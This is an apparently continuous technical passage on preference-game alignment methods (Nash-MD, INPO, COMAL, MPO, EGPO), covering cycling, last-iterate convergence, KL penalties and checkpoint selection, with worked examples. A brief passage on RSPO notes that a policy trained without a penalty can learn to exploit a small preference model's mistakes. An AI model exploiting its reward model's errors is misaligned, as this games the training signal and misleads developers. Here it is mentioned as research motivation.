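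A smaller step slows the outward spiral but does not reverse it. With any step size, the KL divergence stays at or above its starting value of 0.087. Among policies at least that far from equilibrium, (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) has the highest worst-case win rate, 48.3%, so no iterate can exceed that, however long training lasts. The regret bound shows that after 10,000 rounds with η = 0.03, the average policy's worst-case win rate is at least 49.2%.

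### Closed orbits in continuous time

As the step size shrinks toward zero, the update approaches a smooth motion in which each response's probability changes at the rate

dπ(y)/ds = π(y) · [ P(y ≻ π) − 1/2 ]

where s is the number of rounds multiplied by η. The push away from equilibrium is proportional to η² per round, so it disappears in this limit. With no pull either, the KL divergence from the equilibrium stays constant. The possible policies over three responses form a triangle, and the policies at a fixed divergence form a closed curve around the equilibrium. The policy travels round this curve forever. Near the equilibrium of the A, B, C game one loop takes about 63 units of s, or 63 rounds at η = 1.

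With more responses, the path need not close exactly. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved in 2018 that, from almost every starting point, it still returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites this work to explain why the last policy in self-play tends to circle the equilibrium.

The average policy over one closed loop is exactly the equilibrium. Every log-probability returns to its starting value at the end of the loop, so P(y ≻ π) − 1/2 averages to zero over the loop for every response y. Every response therefore wins exactly half the time against the average policy.

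A real update takes a finite step in the direction the policy is moving at the start of the step. Because the orbit curves, the update lands slightly outside it. With small steps this drift is slight, and the final checkpoint's guarantee depends mostly on when training stops. On the orbit through equal probabilities, the worst-case win rate varies between about 40.4% and 48.3%. In the run of 10,000 rounds at η = 0.03, the policy would circle the equilibrium more than four times.

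### Games with a majority winner

If we reverse one comparison in the example so that A beats C 80% of the time, A beats both other responses. The equilibrium policy then always answers A, and the pull is no longer zero.

Suppose the majority winner beats every other response with probability at least 1/2 + m, and let q be the probability that the current policy gives some other response. The pull is then at least ηmq. For η up to 2, the push is at most η² times the variance of the responses' win rates. The winner's own win rate is within q/2 of one half, and the others are within 1/2 of it, so the variance is less than q/3. The divergence changes by at most

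η²q/3 − ηmq = −ηq (m − η/3)

This is negative whenever η is below 3m. The divergence then falls in every round until q approaches zero, so the final checkpoint converges to the equilibrium.

In the altered game, m is 0.1, so the argument covers step sizes below 0.3. The update converges even at η = 10, where each round divides the ratio of B's probability to A's by e (about 2.72) and the ratio of C's to A's by e³ (about 20.1). By round 6, the policy answers A 99.3% of the time and guarantees 49.9%. The average of the six iterates guarantees only 46.8%, because it includes the early ones.

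Swamy and colleagues prove that, in games with a clear winner, the ratio of a losing policy's probability to the winner's falls at least as fast as exp(−ηtΔ / 2N), where N is the number of policies and Δ is the winner's margin on their scale from −1 to 1. N is enormous for a language model, so the bound guarantees little over any realistic number of rounds. The proof also assumes that no loser beats another loser by more than Δ. This assumption fails in the altered game because B beats C by more than A beats B.

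Some games lie between the two cases. If three responses form a cycle and each beats every response outside it, small updates remove the outside responses, and the policy then keeps circling among the three. Each prompt has its own game, so a model's answers may settle on some prompts while they keep changing on others. How much worse the final checkpoint is than the average therefore depends on how common preference cycles are.

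### Cycling in experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on three options whose preferences form a cycle, training a small network for 50 million steps with several sets of margins. In such a game, each option's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the A, B, C game, the margins above one half are 0.2 between B and C, 0.3 between A and C, and 0.1 between A and B, which gives (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) again. They report that SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly, but they measured the average choice over the entire training run. The result supports the theorem about the average but does not show whether the last network was close to equilibrium.

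Their simulated robot shows this motion, since it swept round a circle during training. Direction had a weight of 0.7 in the preference between two final positions, and a run lost to one that finished up to an eighth of a turn ahead of it. The other 0.3 was for getting at least 10 units from the center, because the robot could change direction too easily near it. Swamy and colleagues also gave the training algorithm a fixed bonus for randomness, since the equilibrium has to be random.

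Swamy and colleagues plotted the robot's final position every 100,000 training steps. The positions traced circles with a radius of about 10 in all 10 random seeds. Together, the positions resembled the equilibrium, although the researchers could not compute it exactly and did not measure how exploitable any single policy was.

Wang and colleagues plot the duality gap of the last policy in Kuhn poker, a two-player bluffing game with three cards. Standard deep reinforcement-learning methods converged poorly even in this small game. The curves are a brief illustration, with little detail about the setup. Kuhn poker also has hidden cards and several moves, so these results can only suggest what happens in a preference game.

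Liu and colleagues make the most direct comparison. In their game of three responses, b beats a and c beats b, each with probability 0.9, while a beats c with probability 0.8. The equilibrium probabilities of a, b and c are 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11, and every method started from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

| Method | What the iterates did |
|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, with exact win rates | Moved away from the equilibrium and cycled |
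| Iterative IPO | Cycled |
| SPPO | Cycled |
| Iterative DPO | Jumped between nearly deterministic policies |
| INPO | Converged to a different policy |
| COMAL | Converged to the equilibrium |

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model but still assumes the Bradley–Terry model. IPO, a variant, drops this assumption, and minimizing its loss exactly is the same as one multiplicative-weights update. SPPO approximates that update, so it behaves similarly. Liu and colleagues suggest that iterative DPO jumps between responses because each round ends with a policy that nearly always gives one response, and the next batch of comparisons then favors the response that beats it. INPO (Zhang and colleagues) and COMAL both use a KL penalty to stop the cycling.

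In Liu and colleagues' 2026 plots, the duality gap of multiplicative weights stays above 0.1 for more than 4,000 iterations, so no iterate during that stretch guarantees even a 45% win rate. In this game, a policy that gives no probability to one of the three responses can guarantee at most 39.1%, however it divides its probability between the other two.

### Best, random and last iterates

A developer who wants a single model could keep an earlier checkpoint instead of the last one. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence...*, distinguish three guarantees for a single iterate according to which duality gap they bound:

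- last iterate: gap(π_T)
- random iterate: (1/T) Σ gap(π_t), the expected gap of an iterate picked at random
- best iterate: the minimum of gap(π_t) over all rounds t

If a last-iterate bound holds at every T and goes to zero as T grows, the other two gaps also go to zero. A small random-iterate gap implies that at least one iterate is good.

A developer who picks one checkpoint at random and keeps it can get a weaker guarantee than the averaged policy provides, because opponents can exploit that checkpoint's weaknesses. After the ten rounds in the table, the averaged policy guarantees a win rate of 48.0%, while a randomly chosen checkpoint guarantees 39.6% on average. The last checkpoint guarantees 23.9%. The best one guarantees 46.7%, but it is the starting policy, so choosing it would discard all the training.

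Cai and colleagues show that these guarantees can differ even for optimistic multiplicative weights, an algorithm designed to reduce cycling. It counts the latest round's payoffs twice, as a forecast of the next round. For two-player games where each player has two actions and an equilibrium uses every action, they prove that the best iterate's gap after T rounds shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/6), up to a constant that is the same for every such game. A bound that holds across all these games can shrink no faster than about 1/log T for a random iterate, and it cannot go to zero for the last iterate.

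The difficult games have an equilibrium in which one player uses one action with a small probability, roughly δ. At some point, the algorithm spends about 1/δ consecutive rounds with a large gap. A developer who stopped during those rounds would get a poor policy, even though the algorithm had already produced better ones. The last iterate eventually converges in any single such game, but the wait grows without limit as δ shrinks. These two-action examples are not preference games, because a preference game with two responses always has a majority winner or a tie.

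When plain multiplicative weights is run on a game whose equilibrium uses every response, even the best iterate may not come close to equilibrium. In the A, B, C game, no iterate guarantees more than 48.3%, so even the best checkpoint would have a weaker guarantee than the average.

### Choosing a checkpoint on validation data

In practice, developers do not know each checkpoint's duality gap, so they usually compare checkpoints by a validation score, such as the win rate against one or a few other models. The duality gap depends on the strongest possible opponent, which can differ between checkpoints. The lowest win rate against a few tested opponents is only an upper limit on the worst-case win rate.

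The ten rounds of the example show how misleading such a score can be. The round 4 checkpoint does best against the starting policy, winning 52.9% of the time, but its worst-case win rate is 42.8%, lower than the starting policy's 46.7%. Against a rival model that always answers B, the round 10 checkpoint does best, winning 58.8% of the time. It also has the lowest worst-case win rate of the ten, because it almost always answers A and so loses to C.

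A language model has far too many possible responses for a developer to test every checkpoint against all of them, as they could with only three. To estimate the gap more closely, a developer would have to train a new opponent against each checkpoint, and even then a stronger opponent might exist.

Choosing a checkpoint on validation data can still protect against training failures. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for up to 18 iterations, iterative IPO and INPO both got much worse at iteration 7. They therefore used the checkpoints from iteration 6 for those two methods and the final checkpoint for COMAL. They suspect that the Llama model's extensive earlier training made further updates more delicate. Preference cycles are probably not the cause, since INPO's penalty prevents cycling in theory and both methods remained stable on Qwen2.5-7B.

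In an earlier experiment with a smaller model, checkpoints were selected by validation loss, which measures how well a policy fits the training objective on held-out data. It does not test the policy against an opponent.

The Llama experiment also shows how much the choice of opponent matters with real language models. Against the starting model, iterative IPO won 94.2% of its comparisons, INPO 92.9% and COMAL 90.4%, so a developer choosing among the three checkpoints by this win rate would have rejected COMAL. But when the same automatic judge compared the trained models directly, COMAL won 60% of its comparisons against iterative IPO and 64% against INPO.

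## Guarantees for the last policy when leaving the reference model is penalized

A penalty for leaving the reference model stops the cycling. It gives the game a single equilibrium and pulls the policy toward that equilibrium in every round, and the last iterate of several algorithms provably converges to it. But this is the equilibrium of the regularized game. In the original game, the equilibrium policy is guaranteed a win rate of at least one half only against opponents that are at least as close to the reference model as it is.

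### The penalized game and its single equilibrium

In the regularized game, the first player's payoff is

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

The penalty subtracts τ from a policy's win rate for each nat of divergence from the reference model. At τ = 0.01, a policy 10 nats from the reference model loses 10 percentage points. The two players' payoffs still add to one, so a minimax theorem again gives an equilibrium policy, π\*_τ, with a payoff of at least 1/2 against every opponent.

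Munos and colleagues prove that there is only one such policy. In short, if π_a and π_b are both equilibria, each gets at least 1/2 against the other, and since the payoffs add to one, each gets exactly 1/2. Then π_b does as well against π_a as π_a does against itself, so both are best replies to π_a. But π_a has only one best reply, because the win rate is linear in the policy and the KL penalty is strictly convex, so π_a and π_b are the same.

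The best reply to an opponent π′ gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π′)/τ). The equilibrium policy is its own best reply, so

π\*_τ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π\*_τ) / τ )

It reweights the reference model's responses without giving any of them zero probability. The table shows the solution to this equation for the game in which A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%, with a reference model that picks each response equally often.

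| τ | A | B | C | KL from reference | Worst-case win rate, original game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 34.6% | 34.2% | 0.001 | 46.3% |
| 0.1 | 24.4% | 47.8% | 27.9% | 0.046 | 46.9% |
| 0.03 | 28.5% | 51.9% | 19.7% | 0.081 | 48.9% |
| 0.01 | 31.5% | 51.0% | 17.5% | 0.086 | 49.7% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 0.087 | 50.0% |

At τ = 1, the equilibrium policy guarantees slightly less than the reference model, whose worst case is 46.7%. The policy answers A less often than the reference model does, because A does badly against that model. This helps an opponent that always answers B, since A is the response that beats B.

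### How Nash-MD pulls the policy inward

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, starts each round by mixing the current policy geometrically with the reference model:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ)

It then applies the multiplicative-weights update to the mixture, using win rates against the mixture:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp( η P(y ≻ m_t) )

Suppose a policy in the example has drifted to answering A 91.5% of the time, B 7.0% and C 1.5%. With η = 2 and τ = 0.1, the first step mixes in the reference model with a weight of 0.2 in the exponent, which gives 85.8%, 11.0% and 3.2%. The second step raises the probability of C, which beats A, and gives 85.6%, 9.3% and 5.1%. Plain multiplicative weights would have given 91.6%, 5.8% and 2.5%, making B even rarer, although B is the most common answer at equilibrium.

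The convergence proof follows the distance from π\*_τ through both steps. Mixing gives

KL(π\*_τ ‖ m_t) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π\*_τ ‖ π_t) + ητ [ KL(π\*_τ ‖ π_ref) − KL(m_t ‖ π_ref) ]

The second step raises the divergence by at most η[1/2 − P(π\*_τ ≻ m_t)] + 2η². Together, the two square brackets contribute η[1/2 − P_τ(π\*_τ ≻ m_t)]. This cannot be positive, because π\*_τ gets at least 1/2 against every opponent in the regularized game. The terms combine this neatly only because the opponent is the mixture m_t. What remains is

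KL(π\*_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π\*_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η²

In the unpenalized A, B, C game, nothing pulled the iterates back toward the equilibrium. The penalty adds a pull equal to ητ times the distance from equilibrium, so it grows as the policy moves away, while the outward push stays below 2η².

With a fixed step size, the inequality eventually brings the divergence down to about 2η/τ but no further. Nash-MD with a fixed step also settles slightly away from π\*_τ, because it settles on a best reply to the mixture and not to itself. Shrinking steps remove this error. With η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)), Munos and colleagues obtain their main theorem:

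KL(π\*_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / ( τ²(T+1) )

The bound does not depend on the number of possible responses, and it also holds with prompts if KL is averaged over them. Hoeffding's lemma, used earlier to bound regret, can improve the constant by replacing the 2η² term with η²/8. The same induction then gives 1/(2τ²(T+1)), which is 16 times smaller but depends on τ and T in the same way.

### INPO and MTPO

Nobody can sample exactly from a geometric mixture of whole responses at a reasonable cost, so the Nash-MD experiments mixed one token at a time, which the theorem does not cover. INPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, avoids the problem by taking its opponent's responses from the current policy:

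π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) )

The mixture now appears only in the formula for the new probabilities. INPO fits those probabilities by regression on pairs of sampled responses and needs only the winner of each pair.

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees for the exact update. Theorem 3 bounds the averaged policy's duality gap in the regularized game by a constant times max(Bτ, 1)·√(D/T). B limits how far any response's log-probability may move from its value under the reference model, and D is the largest KL divergence of any allowed policy from the starting policy. The proof combines the regret argument with the convexity of KL, which ensures that the averaged policy's penalty is no larger than the average penalty of its iterates.

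Theorem 4 concerns the last iterate:

KL(π\*_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 32 C² / ( τ²(T+1) ), with C = max(Bτ, 1)

INPO returns its last policy, so only Theorem 4 applies to the model it produces. Theorem 3 uses a fixed step size proportional to 1/√T, while Theorem 4 uses the same shrinking step sizes as Nash-MD.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues fixed the step size at 200 (their η, set to 0.005, is its inverse) and set τ to a third of 0.005, or about 0.0017. For a fixed step size, their one-round inequality only brings the bound on the divergence down to about 8C²η/τ, where η is now the step size itself. Here that is at least 960,000 nats, so the theory gives no useful guarantee for those checkpoints, however well they perform.

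The exact update automatically satisfies the limit B, although this limit looks like a strong assumption for a language model. The spread between the largest and smallest log-ratio of π_t to π_ref starts at zero. Each round multiplies the spread by 1 − ητ and adds at most η, because win rates lie between 0 and 1, so it never exceeds 1/τ. Bτ is therefore at most 1, and C = 1. The limit is not guaranteed for a trained network that only approximates the update.

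Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, extend this kind of update to conversations in which a judge compares only the finished dialogues. Their algorithm, MTPO (Multi-turn Preference Optimization), applies it at every turn. For a conversation of H turns, they prove

KL(π\*_τ ‖ π_t) ≤ 32 H Q² / ( τ²(t+1) ), with Q ≤ max( 4τH log(1/p_min), 1 )

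where p_min is the smallest nonzero probability that the reference model gives to any action. Munos and colleagues describe MTPO's speed as depending on the inverse of this probability, but only its logarithm enters the bound. The logarithm can still be large. If a single action is a response of 200 tokens, and each token may have a probability as low as one in a million, log(1/p_min) is about 2,760. At τ = 0.01, Q is then about 110, and the bound is some 12,000 times weaker than with Q = 1. With one turn, however, MTPO's update is the same as INPO's, so the argument about spread applies and p_min drops out.

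Shani and colleagues also tested MTPO-τ, a variant that plays against the geometric mixture as Nash-MD does. They trained a small language model to act as a teacher in conversations with a simulated student. In their theory, both versions converge to the same equilibrium, but MTPO-τ won 56.1% of its comparisons with MTPO, averaged over three training runs of each. Two copies of the same policy would tie under any judge, so at least one version had probably not reached the equilibrium. The implementation also omitted the term that keeps each update close to the previous policy.

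### Faster rates

The divergence bounds for Nash-MD, INPO and MTPO shrink like 1/T. In more recent results, the bounds shrink by a constant factor per round, which is much faster in the long run.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* adds a second KL penalty, toward the previous iterate, and solves the resulting game approximately in each outer round. With a parameter η that makes the second penalty weaker as it grows, the bound after k outer rounds is

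KL(π\*_τ ‖ π_k) ≤ (1 + η/2)^(−k) · KL(π\*_τ ‖ π_0) + 2ε/τ²

where ε measures the error in solving each round's game. At η = 1, twenty outer rounds reduce an initial distance of 5 nats to 0.0015 nats, plus the error term. But each outer round is a training run of its own, and at τ = 0.01 the last term multiplies its error by 20,000. The second penalty also has a benefit for policies with shared parameters. Without it, the proof for simple self-play requires τ to exceed a threshold that depends on how the parameters determine the policy. With it, the threshold disappears.

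Koriyama and Liang (2026) show in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that the speed can also depend on how cyclic the preferences are. They divide the win margins P − 1/2 by τ and measure how far the result is from a sum of separate scores for the two responses. This distance, c, is zero if a difference in scores explains every margin. Their algorithm shrinks the KL divergence by a factor of 1 + 1/c² per round, provided the developer knows c and sets the step size accordingly.

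In the A, B, C game, the margins around the cycle are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. No set of scores can remove their average of 0.2, so c = 0.2/τ. At τ = 0.1, c is 2 and each round divides the bound by 1.25. At τ = 0.01, c is 20 and the divisor is only 1.0025. Koriyama and Liang show that when c is below 1, which here means τ above 0.2, the sequence converges without a penalty toward the previous iterate, even if each policy is just the best reply to the one before. For weaker penalties toward the reference model, they know of no method that converges this fast without an additional penalty toward the previous iterate, which brings back the geometric mixtures that are hard to sample from.

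### Which opponents the limit beats

Suppose training has reached π\*_τ exactly. Its payoff in the regularized game is at least 1/2 against any opponent π′. Moving the penalties to the other side gives its win rate in the original game:

P(π\*_τ ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π\*_τ ‖ π_ref) − τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

Zhang and colleagues conclude that π\*_τ wins at least half the time if the KL terms are negligible. It is enough that the opponent is no further from the reference model than π\*_τ is, which is a weaker condition. π\*_τ is therefore an exact equilibrium of the original game restricted to policies within that distance.

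The table assumes τ = 0.01 and an equilibrium policy 5 nats from the reference model.

| Opponent | KL from reference | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The reference model | 0 | 55% |
| A lightly trained model | 3 | 52% |
| A model trained slightly further | 6 | 49% |
| A model trained much further | 30 | 25% |
| Always writes one 200-token text | 200 | None |

The last opponent always writes the same text, so its KL divergence from the reference model equals the text's negative log-probability under that model. This is 200 nats, at an average of 1 nat per token, an ordinary figure that corresponds to a probability of about 37% for each token. The formula then gives 0.5 + 0.05 − 2 = −1.45, which guarantees nothing because a win rate cannot be negative. At this τ, the same is true for any opponent more than 55 nats from the reference model.

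An ordinary opponent can be that far away. Suppose the opponent is the reference model, except that it always returns its most probable response instead of sampling, and that response has 200 tokens at 0.3 nats each. This opponent is 60 nats from the sampled reference model, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The guarantee covers more opponents when τ is smaller. The INPO experiments used a τ of about 0.0017. With that value, and with the equilibrium again 5 nats away, the bound against the single-text opponent is 17.5%.

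These distances are averages over prompts. An opponent that copies the reference model on 99% of prompts and writes the fixed text on the other 1% is only 2 nats away on average. The overall guarantee against it is 53%, but there is no guarantee on that 1% of prompts.

The bound can be below the actual win rate because it leaves out a nonnegative term, τ KL(π′ ‖ π\*_τ). Adding this term turns the inequality into an equality. In the A, B, C game at τ = 0.1, the bound against "always B" is 39.5%, while the actual win rate is 46.9%.

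The loss can also be real. Suppose one text beats every other response 70% of the time, and all the other responses tie. In the original game, the equilibrium policy always writes this text. In the regularized game, the text's win rate against any policy is exactly 0.2 higher than that of any other response. By the formula for π\*_τ, its odds under the reference model are therefore multiplied by exp(0.2/τ), which at τ = 0.01 is e²⁰, or about 500 million. If the reference model writes the text once in a million attempts, π\*_τ writes it 99.8% of the time. But if the text's log-probability under the reference model is −200 nats, π\*_τ only raises it to about −180 and still practically never writes the text. The policy would then win only 30% of the time against an opponent that always writes it.

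### From distance to lost win rate

A checkpoint π_T stops some distance short of π\*_τ. Pinsker's inequality, which earlier limited the loss from distilling the averaged policy, limits this loss too. The checkpoint's guarantee is therefore

P(π_T ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π\*_τ ‖ π_ref) − τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) − √( KL(π\*_τ ‖ π_T) / 2 )

The last term is 5 percentage points at 0.005 nats per response and 50 points at 0.5 nats, which can cancel the entire guaranteed 50%. The actual loss is often much smaller. In the A, B, C game at τ = 0.01, the policy that picks each response equally often is 0.086 nats from π\*_τ. Pinsker's inequality allows a loss of up to 21 points, but the worst-case win rate falls only from 49.7% to 46.7%.

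For Nash-MD, the theorem limits the last term to 2/(τ√(T+1)). Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this limit, while halving τ doubles it. A weaker penalty brings the penalized game's equilibrium closer to that of the original game, but makes the final checkpoint's distance from the penalized equilibrium harder to control.

Some theorems avoid the conversion. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* also bounds the checkpoint's shortfall δ, the amount by which its worst payoff in the regularized game falls below 1/2. Rearranging the payoff as before gives

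P(π_T ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 − δ + τ KL(π_T ‖ π_ref) − τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

This version uses the checkpoint's own distance from the reference model. A developer can estimate that distance by sampling responses and comparing their log-probabilities under the two models, but can't estimate the distance to π\*_τ this way because nobody has π\*_τ.

### Bias or protection

Researchers disagree about whether the gap between the two equilibria is a defect. Liu and colleagues, in COMAL, and Wang and colleagues, in Magnetic Preference Optimization, treat the penalty as biasing training away from the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Their methods keep the penalty's stabilizing effect but remove the bias by updating the reference model during training.

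Munos and colleagues add the penalty because a preference model may be more accurate on responses like those the reference model writes, and because a developer may want to stay near a policy already known to be safe. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) make the same case in *RSPO*, using the example of PairRM, a preference model often used in self-play. PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters and may misjudge unfamiliar responses, so a policy trained without a penalty can learn to exploit PairRM's mistakes.

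If people really prefer the text that wins 70% of its comparisons, the regularized equilibrium misses the best answer. If the preference model overrates the text, the penalty keeps it from users. The algorithm cannot distinguish these cases because KL measures how unlikely a response is under the reference model, not how wrong the preference model is about it. At τ = 0.01, the penalty also fails to stop an overrated text that the reference model generates once in a million attempts. At τ = 0.1, the text's odds rise only about sevenfold, so it stays rare, but an equally rare excellent answer would stay rare too.

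*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows more precisely how a penalty helps when the preference model is imperfect. It assumes that preferences depend on known features of the two responses and that the policy is an exact equilibrium for the estimated preferences. In the simplest linear case with a KL penalty, the policy's shortfall in the true regularized game is at most (2/τ + 1)e², where e is the typical estimation error on responses the policy generates. A second bound, which does not depend on τ, is roughly e. The squared bound is better only when e is below about τ/2, or 0.005 at τ = 0.01, so a weak penalty helps only if the preference model is already very accurate. The result also applies only to the regularized game, so it does not restore the guarantee against distant opponents.

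In experiments, the penalty has usually helped somewhat. Tang and colleagues added tuned penalties to SPPO and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo and adjusts for length. The win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.4% for a Mistral model, from 38.8% to 43.7% for a Llama model and from 50.5% to 51.8% for a Gemma model. When Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty from INPO, its win rate on the same benchmark fell from 42.6% to 41.6%. The benchmark has only 805 questions, so chance could explain a difference of one point.

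These gains are consistent with the penalty guarding against errors in the preference model, since the benchmark's judge was not the model used in training. But they would also appear if the penalty only made training more stable. Because the benchmark uses one fixed opponent, it cannot show whether the penalty raised or lowered the worst-case win rate.

Tang and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for a broader class of convex penalties than the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model, and the win-rate bound holds with any penalty in that class. The choice of penalty determines which opponents count as close to the reference model. If the penalty is the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, any opponent that always writes a single text is infinitely far away, even if the reference model writes that text 99% of the time.

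## Guarantees for the last policy in the original game

Two kinds of algorithm aim for a last policy that wins at least half of its comparisons in the original game. One solves a sequence of regularized games and uses each solution as the reference model for the next game. The other updates the policy against a forecast of its next version. Both compute or approximate the same update, which uses win rates against the next policy instead of the current one.

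### Updating against the next policy

Multiplicative weights multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)). Suppose we measure the win rates against the policy that the update produces:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp( η P(y ≻ π_{t+1}) ) / Z_t

The new policy appears on both sides of the equation, so it has to be solved for. This is the same equation that described the equilibrium of the regularized game earlier, with π_t as the reference model and a penalty of strength τ = 1/η.

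For an equilibrium policy π\* of the original game, one round changes the divergence by

KL(π\* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π\* ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − η P(π\* ≻ π_{t+1})

To find Z_t, take the logarithm of the update and average it over responses from π_{t+1}. These responses win half the time against π_{t+1}, so log Z_t = η/2 − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t). The change is therefore

− KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) − η [ P(π\* ≻ π_{t+1}) − 1/2 ]

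Neither term can be positive. The first term, which increased the divergence in plain multiplicative weights, reduces it here, so the divergence falls in every round in which the policy changes. This holds for any τ, so the penalty does not have to shrink during training.

The table applies the update with τ = 0.1 to the A, B, C game.

| Round | A | B | C | KL from equilibrium | Worst-case win rate |
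|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.087 | 46.7% |
| 1 | 24.4% | 47.8% | 27.9% | 0.042 | 46.9% |
| 2 | 24.5% | 56.2% | 19.3% | 0.020 | 48.6% |
| 3 | 28.3% | 57.2% | 14.5% | 0.010 | 48.6% |
| 4 | 32.8% | 54.0% | 13.3% | 0.006 | 48.6% |
| 5 | 35.6% | 50.3% | 14.1% | 0.003 | 49.2% |

With a fixed reference model, training would stop at the first row after the start, with a guarantee of 46.9%. Moving the reference roughly halves the divergence each round. The worst-case win rate rises less steadily and barely changes between rounds 2 and 4, because the policy spirals toward the equilibrium.

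Moving the reference also fixes the earlier case, where the penalty kept an excellent text out of reach because its log-probability under the reference model was −200 nats. At τ = 0.01, each regularized game raises the text's log-odds by 20 nats. The first solution still practically never produces the text, but the tenth produces it half the time and the eleventh almost always. This assumes we solve each game exactly. A method that learns from sampled responses would never sample the text in the early rounds, so it could raise the text's probability only by accident.

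### MPO and COMAL

COMAL, the method of Liu and colleagues, follows this scheme and solves each regularized game with an algorithm such as INPO. They prove in Theorem 1 that the divergence from π\* never increases and that the last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and it assumes that each regularized game is solved exactly and that an equilibrium policy gives nonzero probability to every response the starting model can produce.

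Like INPO, COMAL needs only the winners of sampled pairs. For a winner y⁺ and a loser y⁻ drawn from the current policy μ, the INPO loss is the square of

log[ π(y⁺)/π(y⁻) ] − ητ log[ π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻) ] − (1 − ητ) log[ μ(y⁺)/μ(y⁻) ] − η/2

A single comparison is a noisy signal, but averaging over many pairs makes the best fit equal to the exact update.

Solving each regularized game exactly takes many steps. Liu and colleagues prove that each step of the inner algorithm multiplies the divergence from the regularized equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ/2, for step sizes η up to τ/(τ² + 0.5). By this bound, reducing the divergence a thousandfold at the largest allowed step size takes about 700 steps when τ = 0.1 and about 69,000 when τ = 0.01. A stronger penalty (larger τ) makes each game easier to solve but moves the policy less, so more games are needed. In one of their language-model experiments,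 Liu and colleagues ran 42 training iterations and first moved the reference policy after 12, when progress had slowed.

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), from Wang and colleagues, uses the inner update

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ [ π_k(y) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp( η P(y ≻ π_k) ) ]^(1/(1+ητ))

The update pulls the policy toward the reference model, called the magnet, and is INPO's update with a step size of η/(1 + ητ). For small enough steps, it reduces the divergence from the regularized equilibrium by a factor of 1 + ητ each time. Wang and colleagues emphasize this linear rate (a constant factor per step), but it applies within each regularized game. For the original game, their Theorem 3.4 establishes only that the sequence of exact solutions to the regularized games converges to an equilibrium.

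They state this result without requiring an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. However, their proof assumes that if the reference model is not an equilibrium, the resulting solution is strictly closer to equilibrium. This can fail when the reference model gives some response zero probability, and the sequence might approach such a policy. The formula above still shows that the divergence cannot rise, with or without full support.

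Wang and colleagues also consider replacing the reference policy every T_k steps, since nobody can tell when a language model has reached the regularized equilibrium. The proof of the corresponding theorem lets T_k go to infinity, so it again relies on the exact solution. An appendix covers approximate solutions.

The practical version of MPO differs from the theory in a more important way. To save memory, it uses the reference model as the opponent too, and replaces both every T_k steps. Between replacements the policy therefore trains against a fixed opponent. Working through the exact updates, k such steps give

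π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( η′ P(y ≻ π_ref) ), with η′ = [ 1 − (1 + ητ)^(−k) ] / τ

This is plain multiplicative weights with step size η′, which approaches 1/τ as k grows. At τ = 0.1, a policy trained to convergence between replacements would follow the earlier ten-round run at η = 10, which ended with a worst-case win rate of 23.9%. The convergence theorem requires the opponent to change along with the policy.

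The method in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* also penalizes distance from the previous policy, but it keeps its reference model fixed, so it converges only to the regularized equilibrium. Its practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the previous policy with a moving average of the network's weights.

### EGPO and the look-ahead step

Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO), from Zhou and colleagues, approximates the next policy with a trial step. It then returns to the current policy and updates it using win rates against the trial policy:

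π_{t+1/2}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) )

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp( η P(y ≻ π_{t+1/2}) )

The first line is INPO's update. With exact win rates, each round reduces the divergence from the regularized equilibrium to at most 1 − ητ times its previous value.

Choosing a small τ gives EGPO a guarantee in the original game. Suppose the reference model picks each of N possible responses equally often. No policy is then more than log N nats from the reference model, so in the original game the regularized equilibrium guarantees a win rate of at least 1/2 − τ log N and has a duality gap of at most 2τ log N. To reach a gap of ε, Zhou and colleagues set τ = ε/(4 log N). The equilibrium's gap is then at most ε/2, which leaves the other half for the error that remains after training. They prove that about 1/(ηε) rounds suffice, up to logarithmic factors.

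A developer must therefore choose the target gap before training. With τ fixed, more rounds bring the policy closer to a regularized equilibrium, which is itself slightly off from an equilibrium of the original game.

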